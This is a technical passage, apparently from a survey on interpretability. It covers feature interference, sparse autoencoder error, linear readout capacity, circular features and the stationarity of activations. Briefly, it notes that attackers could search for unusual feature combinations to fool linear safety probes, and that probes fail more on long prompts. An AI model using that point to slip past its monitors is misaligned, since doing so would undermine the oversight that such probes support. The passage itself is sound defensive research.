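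The word "Beatles" shows the benefit of interference most clearly. The autoencoder hardly reconstructed it from a list containing only that word, but on ordinary held-out text it explained more than half of the variance in whether the word occurred. In 81% of the blocks that contained "Beatles", the reconstruction was better than for the word alone, because related words such as the band members' surnames raised the reading for "Beatles". If interference were only noise, a word would be easiest to read with no other words present.

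The network still had to treat some interference as noise. Blocks about the band that never use the word "Beatles" also raise the word's reading, and the network suppressed these false positives by adding a negative bias and setting negative results to zero. Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words a purely linear decoder could recover at a width of 800, where recovering a word meant explaining at least half of its variance. The decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. That count does not measure how much of the interference was harmful, since a word can benefit from its context and still need the nonlinear step to remove false positives.

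Unlike transformer language models, which compute new features and predict text, these networks ignore word order, read and write with the same weights, and only have to reproduce their input. The study therefore shows that correlations between words in real text are strong enough to make interference useful, but not how much of a transformer's interference is useful. Prieto and colleagues also have no complete theory of when a network will use interference and when it will filter it out.

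On text like the training data, interference from related features raises a linear detector's reading when the concept is present, which makes the concept easier to detect. But the reading then partly measures the context. A detector of "Christmas" that gets much of its reading from "December" will do worse on texts about Christmas in July, and this drop won't show up in a signal-to-noise ratio measured on ordinary text.

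### Interference in the connections between features

Overlapping directions also affect how one feature influences another. The strength of the connection between two features is their virtual weight, the product of the matrices on the path between them through the residual stream. Since thousands of features share a few hundred dimensions there, a network cannot set every virtual weight separately, and some are large by accident.

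Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call accidental virtual weights "interference weights" and describe them as "essentially noise". They trained two copies of a small network, from different random starting points, to reproduce 100 features through 20 dimensions, and compared the virtual weights. The weights the task required were positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy did not predict those in the other. With longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still differed between copies. The researchers present the note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it. Still, one would expect this independence between copies if interference were an accident of training.

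The features in that experiment were uncorrelated. Olah and colleagues also trained a network on two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups never occurred together. The virtual weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were strongly negative. Training doesn't remove a large overlap between two features that never occur together, because the overlap does no harm on the training data. Interference weights therefore reflect the statistics of the data as well as chance.

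In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic measured such weights in a trained one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the block's output using more interpretable features, and kept the remaining error as a separate correction. Then they calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores.

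In one of their examples, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output scores favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This path involves no learned dictionary, so a badly chosen set of features cannot explain that weight. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, which makes 16.8 million direct connections between input and output tokens. The two matrices on the path contain only 2.1 million numbers, so the model cannot set all these connections independently.

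The weight to "utions" has little effect on the model's output. Turner and colleagues estimated how much each virtual weight changes the model's output probabilities, which they called its effectiveness. The weight to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths give "utions" such a low score that the weight's contribution barely changes the probabilities. Among the weights they ranked by effectiveness, the one from "IN" to "E" came second.

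Most virtual weights matter as little as this one. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's loss by about 0.01 nats, so the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats, which lowered that probability by about 7%. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, so removing interference did not make the model simple.

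Turner and colleagues also measured whether individual weights helped or harmed the network's predictions. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average and about 40% raised it, although many of these averages were too close to zero to be sure of their sign. The total benefit was about 13 times the total harm, and the weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful. This is good evidence that much of the interference in a trained network acts like weak background noise, at least for the network's own predictions on ordinary text. It is weaker evidence about linear readouts, because a researcher's detector lacks the thousands of competing output scores that can outweigh a stray contribution in the network.

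These averages also make the interference look weak because they are taken over training text, where harmful interference raises the loss and training can reduce it. The loss creates no comparable pressure to reduce interference between features that never occur together in that text. A noise level measured on ordinary text can therefore be too low for unusual prompts.

### Interference patterns shared by different models

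Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, found that many interference patterns recur across models. Comparing models and keeping only the connections that recur is therefore not a reliable way to remove interference. They examined sparse autoencoder features in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, and looked for pairs of features with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. Many similar pairs appeared in both models. Some of the shared structure also carried over to larger models from other families, with clear effects for some kinds of feature and little or no effect for others.

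The shared pairs had overlaps above 0.4. Random directions typically overlap by 0.036 in GPT-2 Small (width 768) and 0.044 in Pythia-70M (width 512). Overlaps about ten times as large would essentially never arise by chance, even among hundreds of millions of pairs.

Correlations in the training data could naturally explain this overlap. Gong and colleagues suggest that a feature for Beethoven might overlap one for suffering because texts about him often mention his deafness. If so, the two features only look unrelated, and their interference is the useful kind that Prieto and colleagues found. To check how common such links are, Gong and colleagues had two language models examine about 459,000 shared pairs. At least one model identified a plausible link in only 27.7% of them. In a second test, they asked a model which was more related, a strongly overlapping pair or a weakly overlapping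 pair with equally dissimilar descriptions. It chose the strongly overlapping pair 64.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Hidden relationships therefore explain some of the shared interference but perhaps not most of it. The judgments depended on short, machine-written descriptions of the features, so a wrong description could make a related pair look unrelated. The overlaps are also between directions that sparse autoencoders learned, which may differ from the directions the model uses.

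In more controlled experiments on small networks and image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the input shape how features overlap, and that models trained on similar data develop similar interference. This fits with the independent interference weights that Olah and colleagues found, because their toy data had no correlations that could push two networks towards the same arrangement. If two language models learned from similar text, their agreement on a connection is therefore weak evidence that the connection is useful.

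### Reconstruction error

The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an obvious place to look for real noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much structure this error has. They ran publicly available SAEs on about 247,000 activations from text for each of three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear regressions from the activation to the error on 150,000 of these activations and measured the accuracy on the rest.

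The regressions predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. They predicted less of it for SAEs with larger dictionaries and for those that used more directions at a time. They predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Token identity, the length of the activation and the model's loss were much poorer predictors in most layers, so the regressions were not just detecting difficult words.

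Being able to predict the error vector from the activation is weaker evidence against noise than it looks, because the activation contains any noise that is present. If independent noise makes up 30% of a number's variance, that number linearly predicts 30% of the noise's variance. For Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues report the fitted share of unexplained variance as 0.186 + 2.708·D^(−0.317), where D is the dictionary size, which gives 31% for about 16,000 directions. Independent noise of that size, spread over directions in the same proportions as the activation, would therefore be 31% predictable. The real error of such an SAE was about 50% predictable, so it must be concentrated in certain directions, but coloured noise could be concentrated in the same way.

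The squared length of the error is harder to reconcile with noise. If noise is independent of the signal and symmetric (n is as likely as −n), its squared length can't be correlated with any linear readout of the activation, because reversing the noise's sign reverses its contribution to the readout but leaves its length unchanged. A linear regression on the activation would then predict 0% of the variance in squared length. Engels and colleagues found that it predicts at least 70%, so at least the length of the error must depend on what the text contains.

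Features that the SAE never learned would explain why the squared length of its error can be predicted from the activation. Suppose the error consists entirely of these missing features, which have perpendicular directions and values of either 0 or 1. Its squared length is then the number of missing features that are active, and projecting the activation onto the sum of their directions gives the same number. The prediction remains good if the directions are only nearly perpendicular and few missing features are active together. On this account, much of what an SAE leaves out is ordinary signal.

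Engels and colleagues then subtracted the linear prediction from the error and studied the remainder, which they called nonlinear error. In the middle layers, nonlinear error made up a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of directions used at a time stayed the same. The linearly predictable part of the error shrank, as expected if larger dictionaries pick up missing features.

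They proposed that the whole error has three sources: missing features, a dense component that no small set of directions can describe, and mistakes the SAE makes when estimating the features it has learned. These estimation mistakes should make up most of the nonlinear remainder, because an SAE is a nonlinear function of the activation. For example, an SAE whose directions overlap may activate the wrong one or give the right one the wrong strength.

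To test this explanation, they built artificial activations from the output of an SAE, so that they knew every component. They added Gaussian noise to the activations to stand in for the dense component, and added noise to the SAE's reconstructions to stand in for its mistakes. The estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise added to the activations, and the estimate of the mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the amount added to the reconstructions. But the method failed on activations built from random directions, so it depends on structure in real SAE features that random vectors lack.

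Other tests also suggested that the nonlinear error contains few missing features. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest. When Engels and colleagues put SAE reconstructions back into the model, the nonlinear and linear errors each increased the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

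If most of the remainder does come from the SAE's own mistakes, it is measurement error rather than noise in the activation, and a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues tried a slower, more accurate method of choosing the active directions, which reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. This counts somewhat against the explanation, but the method used the same dictionary, so it could not correct errors in the directions themselves.

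Later work supports the view that missing features cause part of the SAE error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, so that the dictionary had fewer subjects to cover. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs trained on broad text, on the same two Gemma models. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percentage points more of the variance, and a smaller share of their remaining error was linearly predictable. Both results are what one would expect if the medical dictionaries contained many of the features that Gemma Scope missed. However, the medical training text had a very uniform format, which may have made the activations easier to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to medicine.

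Any real noise in the activation should end up in the dense component. A theorem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) shows why an SAE would miss it. If variation is spread evenly over N coordinates and the SAE can use only K of them at a time, the SAE can capture at most about K·log(N)/N of the variation. For 60 active directions and the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, that is roughly 14%, up to a constant factor. A larger dictionary would not help much if K stayed the same.

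Scaling experiments are consistent with this. Gao and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small's activations with SAEs trained on pure Gaussian data of the same dimension. The error fell with dictionary size to the power −0.04 on the Gaussian data and −0.26 on the real activations. At those rates, making the dictionary ten times larger removes about 9% of the error on Gaussian data and 45% on real activations. Real activations as a whole are therefore far from Gaussian noise, but a small Gaussian component in them would leave an error that larger dictionaries hardly reduce.

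The formula for Gemma 2 9B has such a floor, at 18.6% of the variance. Engels and colleagues found that it lies above the level of the nonlinear error, so part of it could be a dense component. That component is the best candidate for noise in the ordinary sense, but the floor is an extrapolation to dictionaries larger than any they tested. Features that lie along curves could also contribute to the floor, because a dictionary needs many straight directions to approximate a curve.

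## Separability: whether features can be read apart

Interference does little harm if a decoder can work out which features caused it. People who call a network's features "linear" may be making any of three claims. The storage claim, which is the linear representation hypothesis itself, is that activations are weighted sums of feature directions. The access claim is that a linear readout can recover each feature's value from the sum. The discovery claim is that a researcher can find the directions from unlabeled activations alone. Adding a steering vector relies mainly on storage, linear probes rely on access, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on all three. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that linear access can take many more dimensions than storage alone.

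### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues give a very small example of features that a network stores linearly but a linear readout cannot recover well. Two independent features, with values s and t, are each present with probability p and have the value 1 when present. A network with a single dimension stores them in opposite directions, as x = s − t, which was also an option for "Hong" and "Kong". A rectifier, which sets negative numbers to zero, reads s from x and t from −x. The linear estimate of s with the smallest average squared error is p + x/2. With p = 0.01, the two decoders give these estimates of s:

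| Features present | Activation x | Rectifier | Best linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Only s | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Only t | −1 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The rectifier is wrong only when both features are present, which happens on one token in 10,000. This leaves a fraction p/(1 − p), or about 1%, of each feature's variance unexplained, and that fraction shrinks as the features become rarer. The linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance however rare the features are, because s and t always contribute equally to the variance of x.

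A feature can be present even when a linear readout of it scores low. In the table, the linear estimate is 0.51 when s is present alone and at most 0.01 when s is absent. A threshold of 0.25 therefore detects s as reliably as the rectifier does, even though the estimate of its value is poor.

Even with many features, a linear readout can explain little of a feature's variance and still detect the feature reliably once a threshold is applied. A bound that Shi and colleagues derive for uncorrelated features of equal variance implies that linear readouts explain, on average, at most a fraction d/m of each feature's variance, which is 4% for m = 100,000 features at a width of d = 4,096. Yet with 50 features active at a time and random directions, a threshold of 0.5 gives only about three false alarms per million tokens for each feature. Each feature is present on about 500 tokens per million,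 so more than 99% of its alarms are correct. The explained variance is low because small errors, which the threshold removes, add up over the many tokens without the feature to far more than the variance of such a rare feature.

### How much width a linear readout needs

Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers from fewer measurements, provided that most of the numbers are zero. Here the list contains the m feature values, of which at most k are nonzero, and the measurements are the d coordinates of the activation. Basis pursuit, a standard nonlinear decoder, picks the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all the sets that would produce the activation.

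Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting the activation onto each direction gives readings of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so all three features seem to be present. Basis pursuit instead finds the combination of features that reproduces the activation with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. The third feature alone reproduces it with a coefficient of 1, while the first two together need coefficients that add up to 1.4, so basis pursuit returns only the third feature.

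With suitable feature directions, such as random ones, basis pursuit exactly recovers every combination of up to k active features out of m when the width is of order k log(m/k). This width is plausible because specifying which k features are active takes roughly k log₂(m/k) bits, so each dimension needs to carry only a fixed number of bits.

Garg and colleagues ask what happens if the decoder must be linear. Each feature gets one fixed set of weights, and its reading must be within ε of its true value for every combination of up to k active features with values between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they prove that a width of order

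k² log m

is enough, and that the width must be at least of order

(k²/log k) log(m/k).

The lower bound also requires m to be large compared with k³. If k stays the same, the number of readable features can still grow exponentially with the width. The width needed for linear access rises mainly with the number of features active at once. Suppose there are a million features and the number active at once doubles from 10 to 20. The nonlinear formula, k log(m/k), grows by a factor of 1.9. The lower bound for linear readouts grows by a factor of 2.9, and the width sufficient for them grows by a factor of 4.

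The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random feature directions, with the same directions as readouts. Interference is at most k times the largest overlap, so it stays below ε if every overlap is below ε/k. Two random directions overlap by more than ε/k with probability at most 2·exp(−dε²/2k²). There are about m²/2 pairs, so once d exceeds 4k² ln(m)/ε², some choice of directions keeps all the overlaps small enough. The k² appears because random overlaps shrink only as 1/√d, so halving them takes four times the width.

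The lower bound must also hold for cleverer choices of weights. Garg and colleagues put the response of every readout to every feature direction into an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d because all the information passes through d dimensions. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have some sizeable off-diagonal entries. If d is too small, every group of about m/(4k) features therefore contains a pair in which one feature's readout responds to the other by more than ε/k.

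Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, then shows that there must be enough such pairs for at least one readout to respond this strongly to 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so if those k features are active together, their contributions add up to an error greater than ε.

These formulas omit constant factors, so they don't give an actual width. The constants are known for the random construction, which needs about 22,000 dimensions for 10 active features and 88,000 for 20, given a million features and an allowed error of 0.5. Large models have only several thousand dimensions. But other constructions might need fewer than the random one, and the constant in the lower bound is unspecified, so we can't tell from the theorems whether 4,096 dimensions are enough.

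Constants can matter a lot when capacity is exponential. *The Ball and the Box* considers units that detect whether several features are all present. In the limit of many active features, changing only the unit's threshold can reduce the number of features a layer tolerates from m to the fourth root of m, for example from a million to about 32.

### Readouts for overlapping directions

For linear readouts to work, each readout has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but the feature directions don't have to be perpendicular to one another. Suppose "is about cats" has the direction (1, 0) and "is happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The weights (1, −0.75) give 1 on the cat direction and 0 on the happy direction, and the weights (0, 1.25) do the reverse. These weights read both features exactly, whereas projecting onto either feature's direction would also pick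 up 0.6 of the other feature. As with the matched filter, the best weights for detecting a feature differ from the direction that carries it.

Garg and colleagues construct a more extreme case. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors and use each one as both a feature's direction and its readout. Then they add one fixed vector to all the directions and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the readouts. If the added vectors are three times as long as the original ones, any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and each direction is about 84 degrees from its own readout. The readouts still work because the vector added to them barely overlaps with the vector added to the directions.

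This arrangement needs more width, by a constant factor, and its longer readouts pick up about three times as much white noise. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all directions and readouts have lengths close to 1 and the error is small, each readout must nearly coincide with its own feature's direction, and different features must have nearly perpendicular directions. A large overlap between two feature directions therefore doesn't by itself show that a network confuses the features. Whether it does depends on which readouts the later layers use and how much noise those readouts pick up.

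### The worst case and the average case

Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function, such as a rectifier, to each readout barely reduces the width needed. Their theorem requires a correct answer for every combination of up to k features, however rare. The code x = s − t doesn't meet this requirement for k = 2, because x is zero both when the two features are present and when neither is, so no decoder can tell those cases apart. A rectifier could still raise the explained variance from 50% to 99% in that example because explained variance is averaged over tokens, and only one token in 10,000 has both features.

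If only one feature is ever present at a time, thresholds can separate any number of features in two dimensions, with the feature directions placed around a circle. Projecting onto a feature's direction gives 1 when that feature is present and less than 1 when any other feature is, so a threshold just below 1 detects it if there is no noise. This fails once two features can occur together, because a feature's two close neighbours can add up to a projection of almost 2 even when the feature itself is absent.

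Worst-case interference can also be much larger than typical interference at realistic widths. With 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 50 features with the largest overlaps of the same sign would together shift a reading by about 2.8, while a typical set of 50 would shift it by about 0.11.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives a guarantee for typical cases. Take any fixed set of k active features with values of at most 1, and choose all the feature directions at random. Without other noise, all the readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

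d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

With a million features, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 1,500 dimensions for 10 active features and 3,100 for 20, compared with 22,000 and 88,000 for the worst-case construction. In simulations with up to 4,096 features, a Gaussian approximation based on the same reasoning closely predicted the failure rate when failures were rare.

These numbers make it plausible that a very large number of features can be read linearly on ordinary text. However, the guarantee assumes that the features' directions are unrelated to which features occur together, and training makes them related. The worst case also still matters to anyone who monitors a model for attacks, because an attacker can search for inputs with unusual combinations of features.

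### Finding the directions from activations alone

Basis pursuit and the readouts that Garg and colleagues study both require known feature directions. A researcher with unlabelled activations has to infer both the directions and the feature values, and several combinations may fit equally well. The directions are identifiable if only one set fits the data and the assumptions, apart from changes to the order, signs and scales of the features.

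Independent component analysis is a classical method for separating mixed signals, such as the voices of several people recorded by several microphones. It assumes that the features are statistically independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. When there are no more features than dimensions, these assumptions let it identify the features' directions and recover their values. With more features than dimensions, independence can still be enough to identify the directions under somewhat stricter conditions, but no linear map can recover all the values.

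This method needs more than a lack of correlation to identify the features. The data can always be rescaled to vary equally in every direction, and then any set of perpendicular axes gives uncorrelated features. The method therefore has to use the shape of the data to choose the right axes. If two independent features have uniformly distributed values, the rescaled data fill a square whose sides are parallel to the feature directions. When both features are Gaussian, the data form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so its shape cannot identify those directions.

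Sparse coding, on which SAEs are based, assumes instead that few features are active at once. Even if the directions are known, this doesn't always give a unique answer. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the standard condition for uniqueness. An activation has at most one explanation with k or fewer active features if no set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly dependent, meaning that no direction in such a set is a weighted sum of the others. If there were two such explanations, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero, which the condition rules out.

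Checking this condition is impractical for large dictionaries, so researchers use simpler conditions that imply it. One requires the largest overlap between any two directions to be less than 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of active features. At a width of 4,096, even a very well-spread dictionary with many more directions than dimensions has overlaps of about 1/64, so this condition can guarantee uniqueness for only about 32 active features. If the dictionary contains a pair with an overlap of 0.4, like the pairs that recur across language models, the condition guarantees uniqueness for only one active feature. Sparse coding may still succeed without this guarantee. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries for which the values are identifiable.

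Learning the directions requires further assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identifiable even when they outnumber the dimensions, under conditions that include a limit on the number of features in each data point and at least as many data points as features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that an SAE can recover all the features in the limit of extreme sparsity, if its dictionary is large enough and no two feature directions overlap positively. In that limit, almost every input has at most one active feature, so each activation points along a single feature direction. Text is much harder because even a short sentence has several features at once, such as its language, topic and tone.

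*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that reconstruction without labels cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together unless one adds further assumptions. For example, if the features "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together with equal values, the activations move only along the sum of their directions. Infinitely many pairs of directions have the same sum, so more data of the same kind would not help identify the right pair.

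An SAE can learn the wrong directions even for features that sometimes occur separately. Suppose every text with the feature "terrier" also has the feature "dog", and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors, b and a. The correct dictionary represents a text about terriers with two coefficients of 1. Another dictionary replaces b with (a + b)/√2 and represents the same text with a single coefficient of 1.41. Both reconstruct every text perfectly, but the incorrect one has a smaller sum of coefficients and therefore a lower penalty under the usual sparsity term. Its "dog" direction is inactive on texts about terriers. Interpretability researchers call this absorption, and Shi and colleagues describe theoretical work by Tang and colleagues that traces similar failures to the training objective.

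A better encoder can solve part of the problem. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested several designs on images of handwritten digits and found that standard SAEs implicitly rely on nearly perpendicular directions, which limits their ability to extract correlated features. The paper proposes an encoder that selects one direction, subtracts its contribution and selects the next from what remains. This makes it easier to choose between overlapping directions, but it cannot identify the correct dictionary when two reconstruct the data equally well.

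### Circular features

SAEs and most probes assume that each feature has one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for exceptions by grouping SAE directions that overlapped strongly and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the reconstructions for days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, as did those for months.

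A position on a circle has two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. If the positions are evenly spaced and equally common, these coordinates are uncorrelated but still dependent, because their squares always add up to 1. Rotating the axes doesn't change this. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Real features meet this definition only approximately, so the researchers measured how close each one came to splitting. The weekday circle was harder to split than typical groups of SAE directions.

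A single direction loses much of the information on a circle. On a circle of months, a readout along the axis from January to July gives the same value for February and December, and for four other pairs of months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use a circle to answer questions such as which day comes five days after Friday. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation along that circle, the answer changed predictably.

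Researchers who think linear directions are enough in practice can reply that a circle lies in a plane, so two directions describe it. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. The sum-of-features model still works if cos θ and sin θ count as two features, but those features are not independent.

Prieto and colleagues found such coordinates in a small network they trained to predict the compass direction from one US city to another. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the two coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%.

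Large language models provide similar evidence. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) tested seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters on questions about which objects are close together in the sky. In six, linear readouts recovered the objects' positions on the celestial sphere, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. The sphere's curvature did not prevent linear readout, although errors of that size leave much of the position unexplained.

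A linear readout can also detect individual values on a circle. If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced, projecting onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative values for the other days. A threshold of 0.81 therefore separates Monday from the rest. This works because each token names only one day. The margin for noise is only 0.19, compared with 0.5 if every day had its own perpendicular direction. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles from Anthropic, describe a similar curved structure both as a set of discrete features and as a position on a curve.

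Some circles in plots of neural activations consist of separate features that tend to occur together. In the word autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, the directions for the twelve month names formed a circle because neighbouring months often appear in the same passages. No two directions were perpendicular, but a linear decoder still recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98. A circular plot alone therefore doesn't show that a network represents a continuous angle.

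Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether points between weekdays on the circle have meaning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that combined each weekday with 22 times of day. If the circle represented continuous time, a late hour on Monday should move the activation well towards Tuesday. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Of the variation with time of day, 99.8% lay outside the weekday plane. When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation mostly moved inwards from one of the days instead of around the circle to the other.

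They also took web page excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the other six. Different contexts mostly shifted all seven weekdays by the same vector. Subtracting the average of the seven versions reduced an activation's typical distance from its weekday's centre from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, which removes about 87% of the variance. This is good evidence for the additive model, because most of the disturbance from the context did not depend on the weekday. Weekdays are naturally discrete, though, so the results may not carry over to continuous concepts such as colour.

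Curved features are hard to discover even when linear readouts can detect their values. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an SAE can represent a circle with a few directions that span its plane, or with many directions that each respond to a small part of it. In practice they found a mixture of the two, in which no single direction revealed the whole shape. Many sets of directions can cover the same circle, which may help explain why SAEs learn different dictionaries when trained from different random weights.

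Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of directions that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. On artificial data with known curved features, this method recovered the correct groups without labels. Grouping directions by similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss such features because directions that respond to opposite sides of a circle may not be similar.

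## Stationarity: whether activation statistics stay the same along a text

Probes and SAEs apply the same weights at every token, and researchers usually fit those weights to activations pooled from many positions. Both practices work best if the activations are stationary.

Let x_t be the activation at position t. In symbols, activations are weakly stationary if

E[x_t] = μ and Cov(x_t, x_{t+τ}) = C(τ)

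for every position t and distance τ, where the averages run over many texts at a fixed position. Setting τ = 0 shows that the covariance matrix of a single activation is also the same at every position. The definition is "weak" because it covers only means and covariances.

Exact stationarity is impossible in models that start every text with the same marker token. Nothing precedes this token, so its activation is identical in every text and its covariance is zero. The practical question is how much the statistics change after this token.

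### What a fixed detector loses

Suppose a detector's noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and the threshold is 3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 early in the text, 0.13% of tokens without the concept cause a false alarm. If the standard deviation rises to 2 later on, 6.7% do, about fifty times as many. If instead the standard deviation stays at 1 and the mean rises to 1, the false alarm rate increases to 2.3%.

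Pooling tokens from the whole text doesn't solve this. If half the tokens have a standard deviation of 1 and half have 2, the pooled standard deviation is 1.58, and a threshold of three standard deviations is 4.74. That threshold gives 0.9% false alarms in the noisy half and almost none in the quiet half. But in the quiet half it misses 77% of occurrences of a concept that raises the reading by 4, compared with 16% for a threshold of 3.

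A fixed filter has the same problem. The best weights depend on the noise covariance, so if the correlation in the noise changes along a text, no single filter is best throughout. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the filter's signal-to-noise ratio fell from 2.29 to 0.74 when that correlation disappeared.

*How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that language models linearly encode how many tokens of their answer remain. That number falls by one with each token, so among answers of similar length, the average activation along the direction that encodes it should change with position.

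Detectors set up on short inputs can fail on long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a linear probe for cyberattack requests that raised false alarms on 1% of short harmless prompts and 14% of very long ones. However, this probe uses the highest value of a running average, which tends to be larger in longer texts even if the noise is stationary. If tokens were independent and each had a 0.13% chance of a false alarm, 74% of 1,000-token texts would contain at least one.

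### Tests on two language models

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested stationarity directly in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. They compared the real activations with surrogates, versions of the data altered to remove the effect of position.

One test measured how many directions the activations occupy at each position. The researchers took activations from different texts at the same position, scaled them to length 1 and calculated

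effective dimension = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity between texts).

If the activations are spread evenly over r perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine is 1/r, so the formula gives an effective dimension of r. The effective dimension rose steadily with position. In the surrogate data, where the order of the activations within each text was shuffled, it was nearly constant. Since the shuffled data contain exactly the same activations, this is good evidence that the activations' statistics depend on position.

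Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise as a growing number of concepts, since later tokens have more context. But the formula does not subtract the mean activation, so a shrinking mean would have the same effect. Suppose half of each activation's squared length comes from a component that all texts share, and the rest is spread over very many directions. The cosine between activations from different texts is then about 0.5, and the effective dimension is about 4. If the shared part falls to 40%, the effective dimension rises to about 6 without any new concepts. Activations would be non-stationary in both cases, but later tokens would need more dictionary directions only if the number of concepts grew.

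A second test compared each activation with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In stationary data, the average similarity at a given distance would be the same throughout the text, but here it changed noticeably with position. The surrogate for this test replaces every similarity with the average for its distance, so it is constant across positions and cannot show how much variation to expect by chance.

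In a third test, up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the 500 activations before it. This only shows that activations depend on their context, though the researchers present it as further evidence of non-stationarity. If each value in a sequence is 0.9 times the previous value plus independent noise of constant variance, the sequence can be stationary even though the previous value explains 81% of the variance.

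The 80% also overstates how predictable an activation is, because the projection uses that activation to choose the best combination of 500 vectors. Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304, so 500 unrelated vectors would capture 22% of the variance if it were equal in every direction, and probably more if it were not. When Lubana and colleagues trained a model to rebuild activations only from learned combinations of earlier ones, it explained 29% to 40% of the variance.

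Dependence between tokens still affects estimation. In the 0.9 example, the average of 10,000 consecutive values is only about as precise as the average of 530 independent ones. A researcher who estimates a mean or covariance from a few long documents therefore has, in effect, far fewer independent samples than tokens.

### The assumption behind the usual SAE objective

For a text of T tokens, standard SAE training minimises

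Σₜ ( ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + λ‖z_t‖₁ ),

where x̂_t is the reconstruction of x_t, z_t is the list of dictionary coefficients, ‖z_t‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lubana and colleagues derive the assumption about time from Bayes' rule. By that rule, the most probable coefficients for the observed activations are those that minimise

−log P(activations given coefficients) − log P(coefficients).

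If reconstruction errors are Gaussian and white, the first term is the squared error, up to constants. The penalty then takes the place of the second term, which describes how probable the coefficients are before anyone sees the activations. Taking exponentials turns the sum over tokens into a product:

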